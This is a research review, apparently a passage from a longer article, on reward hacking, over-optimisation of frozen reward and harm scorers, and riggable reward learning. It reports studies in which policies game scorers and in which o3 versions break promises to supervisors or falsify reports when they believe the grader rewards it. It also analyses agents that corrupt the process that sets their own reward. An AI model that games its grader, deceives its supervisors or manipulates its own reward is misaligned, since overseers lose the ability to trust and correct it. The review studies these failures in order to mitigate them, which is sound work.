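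*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates the patching with a method that detects bad habits during training and penalises replies that show them. In a clinical counselling task, replies averaged more than four of these habits when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, and fewer than two under the new method. The list of penalties still tended to grow, because some habits persisted.

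*Countdown-Code* (2026) partly supports Armstrong's proposal. It subtracted a flat penalty from the reward whenever it detected hacking in a number puzzle. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on programming tests outside the training, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another, so the model had learned something broader than a rule about the puzzle. But both settings involve cheating on code, so the generalisation is closer to avoiding vases of a new colour than to inferring an unfamiliar moral rule.

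### Optimising against a fixed scorer

Over-optimisation of reward models is the same problem, and researchers have studied it for longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting one large reward model, the gold model, stand in for people. They fitted smaller reward models to its judgements, froze them, and trained policies against them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

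gold score = d · (u − v · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and u and v are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = u/v − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller v, which made the peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues found that exploitation of the scorer grew with more optimisation but not with a larger policy, which complicates the claim that stronger systems exploit a scorer more. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same. However, they tried only two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer actively. They also found that a penalty on drift worked like stopping early, limiting the damage without improving the best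 gold score available at a given distance.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the rise and fall. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model looks reliable at first because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. Average quality starts at 0.74. Training with a drift penalty weighted at 0.05 raises it to 0.86, mostly by replacing the second output with the first. With a weight of 0.005, the rare third output becomes the most common and average quality falls to 0.55. With no drift penalty, average quality ends at 0.4.

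The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answers does no damage. Errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation is moving towards. A harm scorer can wrongly clear thousands of dangerous answers, but if those answers earn little reward, training will rarely reach them. The unflagged sedative answer is a problem because optimising for helpfulness moves the policy towards it.

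Recent experiments have found the same failure in other settings. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics against a static reward model collapsed around step 120. Its reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52%. In *CoRe* (2026), the average score that a frozen reward model gave to generated videos rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the model scored the generated videos above real ones. This happened even though an extra training term kept the generator close to real footage.

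A scorer that does better on a fixed test isn't necessarily more robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

None of these scorers measured harm, so the results apply to a harm scorer only to the extent that the rest of the objective also rewards behaviour that the scorer scores incorrectly.

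### Training that favours the grader

So far the policy needed no information about the scorer, because training reinforced whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can also make a model act on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a conflict between the two. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

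The study applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
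|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9%. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

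The tendency to side with the grader over users, leadership or the law rose during training, although the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main tests. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, averaging the results over 14 tests. In a separate model, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

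All the evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have had side effects. If the result holds more widely, it weakens the case for patching a harm scorer. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model what its graders reward in particular settings, without changing what it pursues elsewhere. A frozen scorer would then restrain the model only where the model predicted that this scorer, or a similar one, would apply.

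### Stale scorers and influenced scorers

A frozen scorer keeps its existing gaps, and new ones appear as users, language and the policy's behaviour change. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a reward that has become outdated from one that a policy exploits, and notes that a drift charge fixes neither problem. Retraining can fix both, but a scorer retrained on the system's own activity may also learn from the system's influence.

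*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child decides between banking and medicine by asking a parent, whose answer determines which career is rewarded. The child gets 10 points for going into banking if the answer is "banker", and 1 point for going into medicine if the answer is "doctor". If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother, but is then choosing a reward function instead of learning about one.

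They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it expects to learn, on average. A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) · P(environment | history)

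with the sum taken over all possible environments. If both parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier.

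A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child a point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. In one experiment, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent asked neither and remained half committed to each career. It went straight for the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it earned −0.1 under the correct reward function.

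The same incentive could affect a harm scorer. Suppose developers retrain it on users' reports after every round, and reckless answers in the first round persuade users that fast schedules are normal. From the second round on, the scorer rates the reckless answer as harmless. Over T rounds the reckless answer earns −1 + 3(T − 1) points and the cautious one earns T, so corrupting the scorer yields a higher total once T exceeds 2. Freezing the scorer removes this incentive. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal rigorously in advance.

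As a remedy, they also propose using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For a harm scorer, developers could approximate this by collecting new labels only on answers from an old, frozen model. The current policy then couldn't affect the labels, but the old model might never produce the unflagged answer that made an update necessary.

People's preferences also change for other reasons, including contact with AI systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when this happens. All of them either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system too cautious.

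### Scheduled revision or continuous learning

Developers can reduce the conflict by freezing the scorer within each round of training and revising it between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF. If training credits the policy only for scores in the current round, the policy gains nothing by corrupting the next scorer, and the calculation above covers a single round, where the cautious answer wins by 1 to −1. Persuasive answers can still mislead reviewers by accident, so reviewers need evidence beyond the answers.

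Revising the reward model reduces over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into m rounds, each with a new reward model, adds v · d · log m to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes u and v stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that, with repeated retraining, over-optimisation tended to fall while the gains diminished.

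Continuous updating closes gaps sooner. *Cooper*, which updates its reward model alongside the policy, avoided the collapse and reached 58.05% accuracy. But a program can check answers in mathematics, and a harm scorer has no comparable check. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes the risk of updating without one. In its experiments, a reward model that kept learning from every observed reward would have learned to reward the hack, so the comparison required freezing it. The frozen model worked where the early data already captured the true reward, and led to hacking where they didn't.

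For a harm term, scheduled revision by people therefore seems the better default, with extra revisions when an independent check finds a gap. Its main drawback is delay, since the unflagged answer can spread until the next revision. The policy may need correcting too. The study of repeated retraining found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go, while other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Revised scorers also have to keep detecting the old failures, because the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained quickly returned to hacking when its old opportunities to do so reappeared.
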